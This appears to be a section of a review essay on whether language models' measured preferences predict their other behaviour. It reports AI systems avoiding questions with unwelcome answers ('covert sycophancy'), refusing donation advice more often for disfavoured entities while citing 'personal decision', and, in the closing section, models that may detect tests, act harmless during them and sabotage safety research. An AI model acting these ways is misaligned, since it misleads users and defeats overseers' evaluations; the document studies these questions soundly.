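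Researchers should also run the questions with and without a neutral answer, and report neutral answers, refusals and unreadable replies separately. Counting a refusal as half a vote for each option makes it look like indifference, and dropping it makes the model look more decisive than it was. If researchers leave neutral answers out of a ranking, they should state how many definite choices remain for each option.

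Researchers can also check a model's preferences by rewording the questions, but an average can hide changes in the comparisons that matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, wording or labels. With 500 very different outcomes, that correlation can be high even if many choices between nearly equal outcomes flip. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for the answer's text instead of its number, often moved the responses by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. Researchers who make a claim about two nearly equal options should therefore report the results of that comparison for each wording. They should also state how they accessed the model and whether it could reason first, because for Opus that made as much difference as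 switching to another model might.

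## Do a language model's choices predict what else it does?

Suppose a man picks the animal shelter over the opera house every time a survey asks him which deserves support. If he cares about the shelter, we would expect him to favor it elsewhere too, such as in where he sends money or how hard he works at its jumble sale. If he favors it only in surveys, his past answers still predict his next one, but there is much less reason to think he values the shelter.

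Researchers can test language models in the same way. This avoids some of the problems with forced choice, because a habit of answering "A" shouldn't affect how well a model writes an essay. It also doesn't rely on models' self-reports, which Yamin and colleagues found to be a poor guide to the models' decisions.

### Models that have to do what they choose

Most experiments on models' preferences use imaginary outcomes. *AI Revealed Preferences* instead gave 20 models pairs of real tasks. Each model had to name its choice on the first line of its answer and then do the task.

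One experiment offered models the same job in two lengths, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three of the jobs were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The last experiment used 180 assignments from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of realistic work tasks. To save money, the researchers cut off the answers after 300 tokens, but the models weren't told this before they chose.

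Many models had a strong position bias, so the researchers estimated it along with the preferences. If A is the option listed first, their model is

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \alpha,$$

where β measures how much the model favors a task and α is the pull of the first position. For Llama 3.3 70B on the work assignments, α corresponded to odds of 257 to 1 in favor of whatever came first. The formula can correct for a constant pull of any size, but a ranking for such a model depends mostly on the rare occasions when it picked the second option. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller biases on average, so their rankings are more trustworthy.

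Among jobs that needed the same amount of text, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious. A general wish to save effort can't explain that difference. The difference was also larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though the second correlation isn't statistically significant with so few models.

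*AI Revealed Preferences* calls this tedium aversion, but a wish to avoid mistakes could produce the same pattern. The tedious jobs all had correct answers, and the prompt told models not to show their working, so a longer list meant more chances to get something wrong. A metaphor carries no such risk because it has no correct answer. A job that is tedious but very hard to get wrong, such as copying out the same word many times, could separate the two explanations.

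The researchers also wanted the experiment with questions to include some that matched what models do when left alone. They asked each of the 20 models to write 20 essays about anything it liked. An AI annotator labeled 84% of the essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. The same annotator then wrote 20 questions that might have prompted essays like these, in the casual style of Quora. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of real ones, often by a wide margin. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while ethical judgements and product recommendations were unpopular with all 20 models.

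What models write when they are free to write anything predicts which questions they pick, which is a modest example of transfer. But both behaviours could come from the same tendency to produce a certain kind of text. The leisure questions were also the only synthetic ones in that comparison, so the models may have been reacting to a difference in wording that the researchers didn't notice.

The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. If two questions were alike in the other features the researchers measured, but a model rated one high on this "uncomfortable truth" scale and the other low, the odds were about 6 to 1 that it would answer the low-rated one. *AI Revealed Preferences* calls this covert sycophancy, in which models no longer flatter people but prefer not to disappoint them. That seems a fair description of the choices, but they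 don't show that a model would dodge such a question when asked it alone, as people normally ask questions.

Many of these preferences have no obvious source in what developers reward. Companies want models to do tedious work, and it is hard to see why anyone would train a model to dislike real estate, which was among the least popular sectors. The study therefore calls the preferences emergent. However, it didn't compare the models with untuned versions, which have learned only to predict text, so it can't rule out that the models picked up these leanings from human writing. Models could keep such leanings without being rewarded for them, because when reward training penalizes moving away from the starting policy and treats two answers equally, the model keeps whatever leaning it started with. If people rarely write out long lists of Roman numerals but often write essays about memory, a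 model could acquire both "preferences" from exposure alone.

The labels are another weakness, because a model that avoids real estate tasks may be avoiding something those tasks happen to share, such as long spreadsheets. The researchers acknowledge this and note that they had no human results for comparison.

### Do preferred outcomes make models work harder?

When a model has to do the task it chooses, its choice is more than a hypothetical answer, but the model still reveals its preference by picking A or B. Zhou and Ackerman instead asked whether a model does better work when good work would bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

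They started from the coherent rankings they had fitted for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, using the method from *Utility Engineering*. The ranked outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, country or animal species.

The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model wrote pairs of entries, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the entries in each pair, in both orders, without being told about the outcomes.

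The researchers ran other comparisons in the same format, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "You are a skilled essayist" (or translator, etc.) | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
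| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The outcomes that the models preferred made no detectable difference. Even the top of the interval, 53.6%, is only 3.6 points above an even split, less than a seventh of the effect of asking the model to try hard. These figures exclude ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes. Counting each tie as half a win for each side lowers the win rate from 51.2% to roughly 50.6%.

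Several simpler explanations don't fit the results. The models had room to improve, since the plea for effort made their writing better. Offering high-ranked outcomes didn't beat the ordinary prompt, which offered funding for a children's hospital and which the plea had beaten. Letting the models reason first didn't help on the essays, the only task where the researchers tried it. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably lead to more wins either.

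The one partial exception was the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, where the entry for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. In *do llms have desires*, a summary of the work, Ackerman attributes this to the political policies and suggests that the models wrote worse entries for policies they ranked very low, as they did for harmful outcomes. If so, these models may try less hard for outcomes they rank very low, even though they don't try harder for outcomes they rank high.

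The researchers also chose writing tasks on which a strong plea for effort made a difference because, Ackerman explains, it made none on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. A fair test of incentives required this choice, but the tasks therefore weren't a random sample of what models do. A preference could hardly have changed scores on the standard tests when a strong plea didn't.

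Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't be taken as evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. This is well supported for these models and tasks, but it doesn't establish that the models have no preferences between the outcomes. A translator may much prefer one client's cause to another's and still translate equally well for both, because she considers good work part of the job. Models may similarly adjust their effort when the user asks but not when the stakes change.

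One reason to favor the stronger conclusion is that the prompt made the outcome depend on winning, so a translator who cared about the cause would have had a reason to work harder. Many of the pairs also differed in the number of lives at stake. A person who believed that a good essay would save a thousand lives would surely try harder on it than on one with nothing at stake, and these models didn't. By the outcome-devaluation test, their writing looks more like the lever pressing of an overtrained rat, which continues at the same rate whether or not the rat wants the food.

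But this also makes the result less informative about the preferences that worry people most. If a model works no harder to save 1,000 people than to save one, then working equally hard for two nationalities doesn't show that it values them equally. Its effort may just not depend on outcomes of this kind, while its advice or decisions still do.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A model's advice seems to follow its preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five unnamed leading models ranked 72 entities that could receive donations. They asked each model about every pair and also had it rank 36 of the entities directly. The two methods gave nearly the same rankings, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

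In separate conversations, the researchers then tested whether these preferences affected other behaviour:

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models |
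| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, slightly less in one, no clear relation in two |
| Longer tasks with a web browser and other tools, on behalf of an entity | No detectable relation in any model |

The models' advice closely matches their preferences, but the two questions are very similar. A model asked which of two charities it prefers and then which one a user should support may draw on the same associations both times. To reduce refusals, the researchers also acknowledged in the advice prompt that the decision was subjective, and they note that this may have given models permission to use their own preferences.

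The refusals are more interesting, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The reasons the models gave for refusing also varied with their preferences. Three of the models called the choice a personal decision in nearly all of their refusals about the most-preferred entities, but in only 51% to 61% of those about the least-preferred ones. A user who received one of these refusals could not have known that the model's ranking had made a refusal more likely.

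For the reading questions, the rank correlations can make the effect look larger than it is. In the model with the clearest effect, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred. A rank correlation can be high even if one of the two quantities barely changes. With more than 9,000 questions for each entity, the researchers could detect a difference that no user would notice. They had far fewer trials for the longer tasks and warn that they could have missed a small effect there.

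Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for why preferences affected advice much more than accuracy. Training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of their preferences when the task is to help a user get something right. If so, the preferences might reappear in a model with less of this training, or when it isn't clear what being helpful requires. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text, strong enough to decide between two names but not to change how a model carries out a task. The researchers lean toward the second explanation and propose testing it by varying the amount of helpfulness training. Zhou and Ackerman's results fit either explanation.

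Choices can also fail to predict other choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions and used those estimates to predict the results of games. It compared the predictions with results from the final round, when models have no later rounds to plan for, so a failure to think ahead couldn't explain any errors. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves. Their accuracy about the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied by game and model.

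### Whose preferences are they?

A model's choices also depend on the character it is playing. Developers train chatbots to answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can give the same model a different persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, both as the default assistant and as six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man named Damien Kross.

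The rankings had little in common. The highest correlation between any two was 0.51, and Kross's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. One of the mathematician's favorite tasks was a physics problem about colliding steel balls, and one of its least favorite was a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends.

The prompts explain much of this. The mathematician's prompt described a persona that would always rather solve one hard problem than write a thousand words of prose, so a model that picked the physics problem was partly following instructions. Personas may matter less when the prompt doesn't state their preferences. Slama and colleagues cite work by Lee and others in which models' values stayed stable across various persona prompts.

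Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the model represents different personas' preferences in a similar way internally. They trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to predict how much the default assistant liked each task. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the assistant's utilities. When they applied the same probe while the model was playing Kross, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with Kross's utilities. Kross's tastes run slightly opposite to the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have been wrong about Kross. This suggests that the model uses some of the same internal pattern to represent the tastes of whichever character it is playing.

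The shared part is small, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. It may also depend on using a prompt to create the persona. When the researchers instead trained a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, to be a sadist, a probe from the default assistant essentially failed to predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and a probe from the sadist did no better on the default assistant's. They also looked for a single set of preferences underlying all of Gemma's personas and found no clear sign of one.

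Removing a persona prompt doesn't give us a model that isn't playing anyone, because developers have trained the model to play the assistant by default. Telling Gemma that it was a helpful assistant hardly changed its ranking, which had a correlation of 0.975 with the one it gave without any such prompt. If you ask a friend to order dinner as a miser would, you learn about your friend's idea of a miser, and you can find out what your friend likes by asking again without the game. With a model, asking again without the persona prompt still gets you the assistant's choices, so we can't assume that those show the model's own preferences and that the rest is acting.

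The default assistant still deserves special attention because it is the character the model plays unless told otherwise. Gilg and colleagues think that if anything here has interests, it is more likely to be a persona than a model, because having interests seems to require broadly consistent preferences. Someone who defines preferences as dispositions could avoid asking whose preferences they are by saying that the model is disposed to choose one way as the assistant and another way as Kross. This is accurate, but it means that watching only the assistant reveals little about what the model will choose when a company prompts it to play a pushy salesman.

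### Models that suspect a test

A model might also change its behaviour when it suspects that researchers are testing it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests may try to seem harmless during them and act differently after its release. More capable models will probably be better at hiding this.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed in the role of a research assistant at an AI company. The UK AI Security Institute researchers also examined how inclined the models were to distinguish tests from real use and how well they could do it. These can differ, since a model that never mentions the possibility of a test may still be able to recognise one.

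*AI Revealed Preferences* acknowledges that recent models often recognise when they are being tested, but it doesn't report how often this happened with its own prompts. It gives two reasons why this may matter less here than in most evaluations. First, the models have to do the tasks they choose, so their choices have real consequences for them even in a test. Second, most of the choices have no obvious right answer, so a model trying to please the researchers would have no clear option to pick.

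The argument from consequences is weak. Having to convert 160 temperatures matters to a model only if it minds doing so, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. The argument that the questions have no right answer is stronger, but it supports some findings more than others. It's hard to see why a model would think that researchers wanted it to avoid real estate. If anything, a model trying to look helpful should take the longer list of temperatures, so test awareness would tend to hide an aversion to tedium. But a model could easily guess that it should avoid obscene or harmful questions. It might also guess that an AI is expected to prefer thoughtful questions, which could explain some of the enthusiasm for the leisure questions.

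A commenter on *do llms have desires* raised the concern that the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment didn't believe in the sponsor and so had no reason to write better for one outcome than another. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that when models reasoned in writing, they seemed to believe the scenario much more often than they doubted it.

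The written reasoning is the stronger evidence, although a model can have doubts it doesn't write down. The effect of the harmful outcomes shows that the models processed the prompt's description of the prize, but not that they believed it. The researchers deliberately picked causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, such as research on weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. A model with a trained aversion to words describing such causes might write a worse essay after reading them, even if it was sure the sponsor didn't exist.
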